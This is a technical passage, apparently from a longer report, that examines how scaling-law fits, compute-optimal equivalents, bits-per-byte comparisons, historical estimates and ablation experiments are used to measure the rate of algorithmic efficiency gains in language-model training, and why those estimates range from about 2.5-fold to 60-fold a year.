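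Even a varied set of runs may not determine the scaling law's constants precisely. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the law in the usual way to four real sets of training runs, including Chinchilla's, then searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well. When they extended these alternatives to 300 times the largest run's compute, the FLOP needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Imperfect fitting explains part of this spread, since the usual procedure missed the best possible fit by between 2% and 180%. But on an artificial dataset, two fits within 1% of the best possible still gave FLOP requirements that differed by a factor of 75.

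The 8-billion-parameter example requires less extrapolation, because 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP is only about ten times the largest Chinchilla run. Applying the same constants to a run of 10^26 FLOP is harder to justify, because that is thousands of times the largest Chinchilla run.

Each combination of data and training settings also has its own constants, so better data would change the compute-optimal equivalent of the 8-billion-parameter model. The choice of scaling law matters as well. Fitted to the Farseer runs and extended to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the additive law gives a best ratio of about 380 tokens per parameter, whereas *Skaling*'s form gives 20 to 40. A model trained on 380 tokens per parameter would therefore be compute-optimal under the additive law but heavily overtrained under *Skaling*'s.

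*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, finds that changing the form of the law, the training setup, the evaluation or the curve-fitting method can each significantly change the conclusions. Many of the papers omit details needed to repeat the work. A compute-optimal equivalent is therefore hard to interpret unless its author states the scaling-law constants used and the runs they were fitted to.

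### Comparing models from different developers

The conversion assumes that the run and the curve share a recipe and a way of measuring loss. Models from different developers usually split text into tokens differently, so their losses per token can't be compared. A model that uses longer tokens makes fewer predictions over the same text, but each prediction is harder.

The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which is the same for every model. Dividing by the natural logarithm of 2 converts the unit to bits:

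bits per byte = (loss per token/ln 2) × (tokens/bytes)

For example, suppose model A has a loss of 2.0 per token and its tokens average 4 bytes, while model B has a loss of 2.4 and its tokens average 5 bytes. Model A's loss is 0.72 bits per byte and model B's is 0.69, so B predicts the text better despite its higher loss per token. Bits per byte doesn't correct for cases where one model's training data included the test text or something very like it.

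Calculating bits per byte also requires the probabilities that a model gives to each token, which many companies don't provide. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, use benchmark scores in place of loss. They collected the results of 77 models from 21 families (groups of models that a developer trains in several sizes) on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The scores rose and fell together so closely that a single weighted average of them accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three such averages together accounted for about 97%.

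Within each family, this general score increased in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. The families had different lines, because some turned compute into capability more efficiently than others. Ruan and colleagues picked one family, Meta's Llama 2, as a reference and asked how many FLOP a Llama 2 model would need to match any other model. If P is the model's capability score and the Llama 2 line is P = w × log C + b, the answer is

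log C = (P − b)/w

For example, if the Llama 2 line rises by one point for every tenfold increase in compute, a model half a point above the line has a Llama 2 equivalent of 10^0.5 (about 3.2) times its actual compute.

To test the scale, they fitted their curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP). They then predicted the scores of 30 larger models on tasks that other researchers had thought unpredictable. These predictions were much more accurate than those based on raw FLOP. A related fit, using only weaker models, predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, although OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute.

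The result is not a compute-optimal equivalent, because the Llama 2 models are overtrained to different degrees. Each trained on 2 trillion tokens, which is 286 per parameter for the 7-billion-parameter model and 29 for the 70-billion-parameter one. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a compute-optimal run could match the smaller model with just over half its compute, but would need almost all of the larger model's compute to match that one. Part of the improvement along the Llama 2 line therefore comes from a better split between size and data in the larger models. The scale also depends on the choice of tests, and it can't separate the best models once they answer nearly every question correctly.

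### Magic's comparison with open models

In September 2026 the AI company Magic published *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, which makes this kind of comparison using bits per byte and reports Magic's own measurements of its unreleased models. Magic trained a series of models with increasing amounts of compute and fitted a curve to their losses. It then measured several open models on the same text and read off the compute at which its curve reached each model's loss.

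On private code, Magic's run of 1.58 × 10^23 FLOP and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 0.202 bits per byte. DeepSeek's model has 48.9 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives 9.67 × 10^24 FLOP, or 61 times the compute of Magic's run. Magic reports a ratio of 48 because it compares DeepSeek's model with its fitted curve instead of the single run. The table shows how many times as much compute each open model used as Magic's curve requires for the same loss.

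| Test text | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48 | 31 | 47 |
| Recent research papers | 45 | 41 | 35 |
| Worked solutions to mathematics problems | 127 | 58 | 15 |

The multiplier depends heavily on the text. Magic's advantage over DeepSeek is almost three times as large on the mathematics solutions as on code, but its advantage over Nemotron is smallest on the mathematics solutions. Even among research papers, the multiplier over DeepSeek ranges from 21 in mathematics to 120 in computer science. Magic also fitted curves for 167 narrower subjects and found that the best open model was ahead in some of them. The company concentrates on coding and AI research and says it deliberately neglects subjects such as local news and sport. None of these numbers isolates the efficiency of Magic's recipe, because each also reflects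 how much similar text was in the training data.

The mathematics result needs particular care because Magic generated the solutions with another model, Kimi K3, and kept those with correct answers. A developer who trains on a lot of machine-written reasoning may predict such text well without being equally far ahead in mathematics generally. On the other hand, Magic removed test documents that closely matched its own training data but couldn't check for matches with its competitors' data, so any test text they had trained on would favour the open models.

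Overtraining accounts for some of the gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro was trained on about 675 tokens per active parameter, and Magic compares raw FLOP without correcting for this. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the compute-optimal equivalent of DeepSeek's run is about a third of its raw compute, which would reduce the 48-fold advantage on code to about 16-fold. This estimate is rough because the constants come from dense models and DeepSeek's is a mixture of experts. Magic hasn't published the size or token count of its own models, so outsiders can't make the same correction for them.

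Models with equal loss can also perform differently after further training. Magic briefly trained its models with reinforcement learning and tested them on 400 private competition problems. The model trained with 1.58 × 10^23 FLOP had predicted the mathematics solutions better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it solved 31% of the problems, compared with 65% for DeepSeek's finished model. Magic's model trained with 1.63 × 10^24 FLOP solved 72%. Magic presumes that its competitors used orders of magnitude more compute for reinforcement learning, so the test doesn't show which base model was better.

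## Estimating efficiency gains from past models

Researchers estimate how fast training recipes improve by comparing models from different years and calculating how much less compute the newer ones needed for the same result. Published rates range from less than threefold to about 60-fold a year, partly because the data are poor and partly because the studies measure different things.

### Image models

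Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown made an early measurement of this kind in 2020, which *Algorithmic progress in language models* summarises. They rebuilt popular open-source models that came after AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, had fallen by a factor of 44.

Rebuilding old models takes a lot of work. In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu instead used published results to fit a formula that included the passage of time. They found that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy on ImageNet halved about every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

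### Adding time to the scaling law

Two years later, they and their colleagues applied the approach to text in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from the three-term scaling law and replaced the actual parameters and tokens with effective ones, which grow exponentially with the publication date Y:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N(Y − Y0))

D_eff = D × e^(g_D(Y − Y0))

Y0 is a reference year, and g_N and g_D are the yearly rates at which better recipes make each parameter and each token worth more. If g_D were 0.7, for example, a token would do the work of about two tokens from the year before. With these quantities in place of N and D, the law becomes

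L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−α g_N(Y − Y0)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−β g_D(Y − Y0))

Both penalty terms now shrink over time even if N and D stay the same.

Training compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D, the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. Suppose effective parameters double every 24 months and effective data doubles every 12 months. After 24 months, effective parameters have doubled and effective data has quadrupled, so effective compute has grown eightfold. That is three doublings in 24 months, or one every 8 months.

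Models from the same year with different N and D show how loss depends on scale, and models of similar size and data from different years show how much training recipes have improved. The fit uses both comparisons.

The team gathered more than 400 language models tested on Wikipedia articles (the WikiText test sets) or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of mainly newspaper text. For 231 of them, published between 2012 and 2023, they knew the perplexity, date, parameters and training tokens. They used at most three models from any one paper, so that closely related models would not count as independent evidence. They compared about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. The version they chose has separate values of A and B for each test set but the same exponents and rates of progress for all. It has no loss floor, because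 they couldn't estimate one from the data.

According to this fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is an efficiency gain of 2.7 times a year (1.8 to 6.3). The ten best versions together gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Epoch AI reports that a later calculation on updated data gave a similar central estimate, with an interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year.

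If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, better recipes improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. The team was wary of this number because nothing in their data shows a gain of even 10,000 times. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, and they credit it with 60–95% of the improvement in performance. They also estimated that the transformer, the architecture that replaced recurrent networks from 2017, improved performance as much as about 7 times more compute would have, with an interval from 3 to 46 times. That gain equals nearly two years of average progress.

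The fit can't distinguish a better algorithm from better data, since either one makes a token worth more.

### Separating progress from scale

A more basic difficulty is that newer models tend to have both better training recipes and more compute, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to their performance.

Suppose the compute of leading models grows fourfold a year and their reducible loss falls by 25% a year. If γ, the exponent of the curve of lowest loss, is 0.18, a 25% fall takes 4.9 times as much effective compute. Physical compute supplies a factor of 4, so better recipes must supply the remaining factor of 1.2. If γ is 0.12, the same fall takes 11 times as much effective compute, and better recipes must supply a factor of 2.7. Both values fit the leading models equally well. Choosing between them requires models of different sizes from the same period, and the historical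 record has too few of these to determine γ precisely.

The 2024 fit also wrongly assumes that all developers have equally good recipes at any given date. If developers with better recipes also tend to use more compute, for instance, the fit attributes to compute some of the gains that came from their recipes. Parker Whitfill, an economist who has studied the same question, argued that errors of this kind could make the estimate too high or too low. According to Epoch AI, the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the published one.

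*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tries to solve the first problem by estimating the effect of compute only among models with the same recipe. It replaces loss with a capability score, calculated from 1,324 results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The calculation gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model scores about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. This puts models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. GPT-4 has a capability score of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

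They then assumed that capability depends on training compute F as

capability = k × ln F + b

where k is the value of extra compute and b the quality of the recipe. They measured k within three families of Meta's models, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, each of which has several sizes but a single recipe. The average was 0.168, so ten times more compute adds about 0.39 points. With k fixed, they could calculate b for every other model. Among models that set new capability records, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is worth as much as e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times, more compute.

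The estimated gain depends heavily on k. Llama 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and a gain of about 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 alone gives 0.12 and about 20 times. Allowing for statistical error as well, Ho and colleagues put the range at 1 to 50 times a year. Fixing the recipe separates the effect of compute from that of time, but three families of four models each are too few to estimate k well enough for a precise rate.

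The central estimate originally excluded distilled models, whose compute counts omit the compute used to train the larger model they learned from. Including them changed the estimate only slightly, to about a 5-fold efficiency gain per year. This is weak evidence that distillation matters little, since developers often don't disclose whether they used it.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) accounted directly for differences between developers. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their formula predicts each score from the model's compute, release period and developer. To match models from the last period (mid-2024 to early 2025), models from the first (late 2022 to autumn 2023) would have needed 7.5 times as much compute. The midpoints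 of the two periods are about 19 months apart, so efficiency improved roughly 3.5-fold per year.

This figure covers only progress that developers shared. The most efficient developer got about 60 times as much out of its compute as the baseline group of small developers. Even within one company, after allowing for release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Because models from the same period differ this much, any yearly average is sensitive to which models are in the data.

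Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They estimate that GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B, which implies about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5. That is several times more than the highest estimates for training runs in 2025, so their 80–90% figure may be too high.

### Falling prices

Researchers can use prices to measure efficiency without knowing anyone's training compute. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of running three benchmarks on many models between April 2024 and November 2025. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price on the market, so long reasoning raises a model's cost even if its price per token is low. It then estimates how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell, using models that were the best value when they appeared.

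The cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by a factor of 11.7 a year on competition mathematics problems. The third benchmark, which tests software engineering, had only 13 usable data points, and the interval around its estimate included no progress.

Part of the fall came from competition and cheaper hardware. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Any company can download and run these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of the chips. Their costs fell 4.6-fold a year on the science questions and 4.7-fold on the mathematics. Hardware gets about 30% cheaper each year, and adjusting for this leaves annual falls of about 3.2-fold (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8) for science and 3.3-fold (1.4 to 7.9) for mathematics.

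The threefold rate applies only to the best-value models. When the calculation includes every open-weight model, the adjusted rate on the science questions is 0.85, which means no measurable progress. Progress was also much faster at high scores. Before any adjustment, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores on the science questions fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell 1.7-fold.

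These prices reflect the cost of running a model, so the resemblance to the 2.7-fold rate for training does not confirm that rate. Overtraining, for example, makes a model cheaper to run but raises training compute.

### Catching up with a known capability

The highest rates come from a simpler method. Researchers choose a level of capability, list the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fit a line to those models' compute by release date. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), does this for models from 2023 to 2025. It uses compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index averages ten benchmarks.

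Each level of capability gives a separate estimate of the yearly efficiency gain. The median estimate is 16-fold, and an average that gives more weight to the better-documented levels is close to 60-fold. Taking other research into account, the author expected a gain of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

The individual lines are very unreliable, since many have only a handful of points. One gives a rate of about 30,000-fold a year. In another example, from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. At that pace, the yearly gain would be 5^12, or about 244 million-fold. The two companies probably had recipes of different quality all along, so the fivefold difference doesn't measure a month of progress.

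A critic of the MIRI post raised the same objection to its main result. He argued that the high rate came mostly from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers many observers thought had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When an inefficiently trained model is the first to reach a capability level, the next efficient model appears to show enormous progress, although it may be no better than what other companies could already do.

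When the author repeated the calculation without these models, the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that he had overstated their influence but still considered the method unreliable, because its results depend heavily on choices that shouldn't matter. Even so, the two made similar forecasts. The author expected the compute needed to match the score of a September 2025 DeepSeek model to fall 20-fold in a year, and the critic expected about 13-fold. The median is therefore a better guide than the 60-fold figure in the title.

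Data from Mertens and colleagues show a similar pattern. Models first passed a modest score on MMLU-Pro in January 2023. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach that score had fallen 50-fold by early 2025, or about sixfold a year. With small developers included, it had fallen nearly 8,000-fold, or about 60-fold a year. A single exceptionally efficient model can set the record for least compute, so the measured decline is faster when the group of developers is larger and more varied.

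### Why the estimates differ

| Source | What stays fixed | Models from | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss on Wikipedia and news text | 2012–2023 | 2.7 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score (cost of running open models) | 2024–2025 | About 3 times |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro score (progress shared by all developers) | 2022–2025 | About 3.5 times |
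| Ho and colleagues | Capability score (record-setting models) | Up to 2025 | 6 times |
| MIRI | Capability score (models with the least compute) | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |

Much of the gap between the last two rows is the difference between frontier progress and catch-up. Frontier progress is the rate at which improved training recipes raise the best capability achievable with a given amount of compute. Catch-up is the rate at which the compute needed for an existing capability falls. Catch-up can be faster because followers know that the goal is achievable, can copy published methods, and can train on the outputs of a stronger model, which developers at the frontier don't have. Frontier progress is the relevant rate for forecasting the best future models, while catch-up matters more for forecasting how soon many developers will be able to train a model that only a few can train today.

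The estimated rate also depends on whether performance is measured by loss or by benchmarks. Training on carefully chosen textbooks and mathematics problems may raise a model's exam scores a lot but improve its predictions of Wikipedia articles only a little. Post-training has the same effect, as with the roughly tenfold gain from the first reasoning methods. Rates based on benchmarks include these gains, while the 2024 study of loss mostly leaves them out. But benchmark rates also include gains from training aimed at the tests, which may not carry over to other work.

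Compute counts usually leave out post-training and the larger models that write training data, which further raises the measured rate of efficiency gains. Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer, so part of the apparent saving in training is compute that the developer has moved to a later stage.

Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess was that the efficiency of all training, including post-training and better data, improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. As a check, he compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b and calculated a twofold to fivefold gain a year.

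*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four earlier estimates into a lower rate of about 2.5 times a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. The price-based estimate has half the weight. The rest is divided equally between the 2024 study of loss, the 2022 study of image models, and an experimental estimate of gains that don't depend on scale, which is only about 9% a year. Tadepalli was estimating the efficiency of running models, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Ho's guess about training. It also adds no new measurements, and three of its four sources cover progress no later than 2023.

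Tadepalli models whether AI that does AI research could keep speeding up progress without more chips. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency gains accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, more than all the other inputs combined.

### Byrnes's critique

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) questioned whether such steady exponential progress exists at all. He argued that the 8-month halving time, the threefold yearly fall in the cost of running models, and a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describe three different things, even though they seem to support one another.

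In his account, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction to the split between model size and data were large improvements to the core learning algorithm. He estimates that all other improvements to it since 2018 together amount to a gain of less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. He allows up to a factor of 3 for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5 for five smaller changes that researchers have tested, and 2 for everything else. He considers better data and post-training important but counts them separately.

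He attributes the 8-month halving time to the way the transformer's gains grow with scale. Suppose the transformer's efficiency advantage over older networks is ten times as large at the scale of 2025 as at the scale of 2018. If developers adopted it in 2018 and then only built larger models, the statistical method would show tenfold progress between those years, even though no algorithm had improved.

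Byrnes thinks Amodei probably counted some gains twice in his guess. For example, suppose a company buys more chips and its utilisation drops from 60% to 40%, then its engineers bring it back to 60%. A forecaster who counts all the new chips as extra compute would be wrong to also count this recovery as a 1.5-fold improvement in algorithms. Byrnes thinks the cost of running models is falling mainly because of distillation from ever better large models.

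Byrnes tested his account on nanochat, a small open-source project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a 600-fold reduction. He suggests that the reduction could come from 6-fold cheaper hardware, 5-fold better algorithms, 2.5-fold better use of the hardware and 8-fold better data. These factors multiply to 600, but all except the one for cheaper hardware are guesses, so the example shows only that his account is possible.

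One reader listed more than a dozen recent techniques that the experiments behind Byrnes's estimate had not covered, including an optimizer called Muon that may give a 2-fold gain by itself. A member of the team that ran those experiments replied that they had deliberately studied only the period up to 2023. Byrnes had first put the remaining improvements at 3- to 5-fold but raised this to 10-fold in response to such comments. Another reader pointed out that Amodei had described the current rate, and that the rate may have been lower in earlier years. Byrnes answered that Amodei's wording still implied a total gain of at least 3,000-fold over seven years, which he found implausible.

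Another reply was that the data behind the 8-month figure include models of many sizes from each period, so the fit should be able to separate the effect of scale from progress over time. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fit would show no progress. This would be a good answer if all the models were transformers, but more than half of the models in the 2024 study were not, and most of those were older recurrent networks. A formula that assumes both types benefit equally from scale will understate the benefit for transformers, and some of the difference can then appear as progress over time. The study also tested versions of the formula in which the benefit of scale changes over the years. These predicted the held-out models almost as well as the chosen version, so the data don't rule out Byrnes's explanation.

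In Epoch AI's review, published the same month, Ho accepts much of this. He notes that at 10 times a year, recipes would have improved about a million-fold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which is hard to believe from the differences in their algorithms alone. He thinks better data and gains that grow with scale help explain the high rates. But scale can't explain everything, because models continued to improve in 2025 while training compute grew little. Ho's estimate of 10 times a year and Byrnes's of 30% a year are largely compatible, because Ho includes the data and post-training that Byrnes counts separately.

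Historical records can't show how much of the measured progress depended on larger training runs, because nobody trained the recurrent networks of 2015 with the amount of compute used in 2023.

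## Controlled experiments and gains that depend on scale

Experiments can separate the effect of a better recipe from that of a larger run, which historical data can't fully do. Researchers train one model with an innovation and another without it, keep everything else the same, and compare how much compute each needs to reach a chosen loss. The ratio of the two amounts is the innovation's efficiency multiplier. An experiment that removes one part of a working recipe is called an ablation. Each comparison takes several training runs, so researchers mostly use models thousands of times smaller than those at the frontier.

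### Removing one innovation at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used such experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to look for the sources of the roughly 22,000-fold historical gain. They started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one part at a time with an alternative, usually an older one. Then they measured the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. This loss corresponds to a perplexity of about 200, so these are very weak models.

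| Change | Efficiency multiplier |
|---|---|
| Normalization (rescaling the numbers inside the network) before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer instead of the older SGD | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position instead of sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | Less than 1.05 |

Multiplying such results overstates the combined gain. When the team reversed four changes at once (normalization, position encoding, activation function and learning-rate schedule), the separate results multiplied to 3.55, but the measured multiplier was 1.33. Their explanation is that the parts of a modern recipe suit one another, so an old part does more harm there than it did in the old recipe. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many runs, while a comparison of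 single runs gives 2.7.

The team also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the main type of recurrent network before transformers. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. The separate results implied a multiplier of 21.7, but the measured multiplier was 7.9. Multiplying 7.9 by rough figures from other papers for mixture-of-experts models (2), better datasets (3) and better tokenizers (1.6) gives a total of about 76, and the historical estimate is 290 times larger.

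### How a multiplier can grow with compute

The historical estimate and the small experiments could both be right if the gains are larger in larger runs. Suppose the old recipe's reducible loss is k1·C^(−a) and the new recipe's is k2·C^(−b). A run with the new recipe and compute C reaches a reducible loss of k2·C^(−b). The old recipe matches it with compute C_old, where

k1·C_old^(−a) = k2·C^(−b)

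Solving for C_old and dividing by C gives the multiplier:

C_old/C = (k1/k2)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

If a and b are equal, the multiplier is the same at every scale. If b is larger than a, the multiplier grows with compute, and if b is smaller, it shrinks. With a = 0.15 and b = 0.165, for example, the exponent b/a − 1 is 0.1, so each tenfold increase in compute raises the multiplier by a factor of 10^0.1, or about 1.26. Between 10^20 and 10^25 FLOP, it grows about 3.2-fold.

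The two curves also cross. When b is larger than a, the new recipe is worse than the old one below the crossing point, so a researcher who tests it only on small models may discard it.

### LSTMs against transformers

To measure the exponents, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, all on the same web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each type of model, subtracted a loss floor of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best runs. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. Reversing the four later improvements lowered the transformer's exponent only slightly, to 0.089.

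With exponents of 0.067 and 0.093, b/a − 1 is 0.39, so the multiplier grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. Within the experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times at a loss of 5.3 to 29 times at a loss of 4.4.

The team then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023:

| Change | Multiplier at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the total |
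|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's split between model size and data to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Gains that don't depend on scale, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All three together | 3,360 | 100% |

Because the factors multiply, each share is calculated from logarithms. The two changes whose benefits depend on scale account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The reconstructed gain is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, or about four-fifths of it on a logarithmic scale. Better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in the exponents could explain the difference.

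The second row was calculated from the constants printed in the Chinchilla paper, not measured in an experiment. Using the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues would change it to about 2.4. The total would stay the same, because the team obtained the first row by dividing a measured LSTM-to-transformer curve by the second row.

The first row deserves more caution. The largest experimental run used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the table describes runs tens of thousands of times larger than any in the study. If the gap between the two exponents changed by up to 25% in either direction, and the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP stayed the same, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Gundlach and colleagues' abstract for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML gave a total of 6,930, about twice the later figure, although the share that depends on scale was much the same.

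Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper curve, which would shrink the transformer's advantage at large scale. Earlier findings conflict on whether architecture affects the exponent. Some studies found almost no effect, while one on speech found that transformers improved faster than LSTMs.

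The treatment of mixture-of-experts models has the opposite effect. Gundlach and colleagues give them a constant multiplier of 2, taken from other papers. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites two studies in which the advantage grows with compute. The advantage is 7 times at 10^22 FLOP in one study and 20 times at 10^20 FLOP in the other. Replacing 2 with 7 would raise the total from 3,360 to nearly 12,000, and almost all of it would then depend on scale.

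The totals are far lower for a developer whose compute stays fixed. According to Forethought, an earlier version of the calculation gave a 21,400-fold gain if compute grew as it did historically, but only 155-fold if compute stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The current version gives a gain of only about 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring in ten years. Developers with the most compute have therefore gained the most from better algorithms.

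This supports Byrnes's explanation of the historical trend, at least up to 2023. It doesn't establish how much of today's progress depends on scale, because the study leaves out reinforcement learning and everything else that came later.

### Sorting innovations by their dependence on compute

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides innovations into compute-independent ones, which help by a similar factor at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which have little effect or even do harm in small runs but help in large ones.

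They put the transformer in the second class and estimate its multiplier at 20 to 50, based on translation results in the paper that introduced it. The base transformer needed 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to match an older model that used 7.7 × 10^19, a ratio of 23. A larger version needed 2.3 × 10^19 against 1.2 × 10^21, a ratio of 52. Gundlach and colleagues' curves give a multiplier of about 77 at 2017 compute levels, so the two methods agree to within a factor of four.

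Mixture-of-experts models are also in the second class, with a multiplier of 7 to 11. The upper figure deserves little weight because it comes from comparing the chip-hours used for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which differ in many ways besides their use of experts.

The team tested some of these innovations on nanoGPT, a small public version of GPT-2, at about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* explains that they chose algorithms that recurred across families of models and were feasible to implement, which ruled out mixture-of-experts. They trained a baseline for 50,000 steps and counted the steps each variant needed to reach the same loss. If a variant never reached it, they counted the steps the baseline needed to reach the variant's best loss.

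| Change | Class | Multiplier, 50 million parameters | Multiplier, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (shares part of the attention calculation to save memory) | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (relates each token to only some of the earlier ones) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

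The compute-dependent changes did better in the larger model, as the classification predicts. But the combined gain from the changes classified as compute-independent fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to show whether that decline would continue.

The last two figures in the right-hand column are also inconsistent with the reported losses. In the larger model, both variants reached a lower loss (3.535 and 3.418) than the baseline (3.542), so their multipliers should be at least 1 by the team's definition. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about exact multipliers, though the lower losses support the view that these methods improve with scale.

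FLOP counts don't capture every gain in training speed. FlashAttention cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320 by changing how the chip moves data in and out of memory. It left the number of operations unchanged, so its multiplier is about 1.

### The scale at which to measure a gain

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the reference recipe. Gundlach and colleagues give an example much like Byrnes's, in which a developer trains mixture-of-experts transformers with more compute every year and never changes the recipe. The developer's efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against a dense transformer, over which they assume a constant twofold gain.

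Ho and colleagues avoid this complication by assuming that better recipes raise only b in their capability formula, k × ln F + b, so the multiplier is the same at every scale. If a new recipe instead raised k to k′, the multiplier would be F^(k′/k − 1), a power of compute as in the formula above. They left this case for future work.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, shows two ways to measure a gain, even with last year's recipe as the reference. Like Tadepalli, he was asking whether AI research done by AI could keep accelerating without more chips. Such forecasts often compare past growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in research effort. If some of the efficiency gains came from larger runs, those gains would not recur once compute stopped growing.

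In his invented example, a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026, using an improved recipe. It could compare the recipes at either scale:

| | At the new run's scale | At the old run's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used with the 2026 recipe | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Compute the 2025 recipe needs to match it | 10^26 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
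| Multiplier | About 3 | 2.5 |

The first measure is how much compute the new recipe saved on the model the company built. It is the right measure for calculating that model's effective compute, which is 10^26 FLOP relative to the 2025 recipe. It also suits forecasts in which training runs keep growing. The second measure is how much the company would have gained from better algorithms if its runs had stayed the same size, and it suits forecasts in which compute is fixed.

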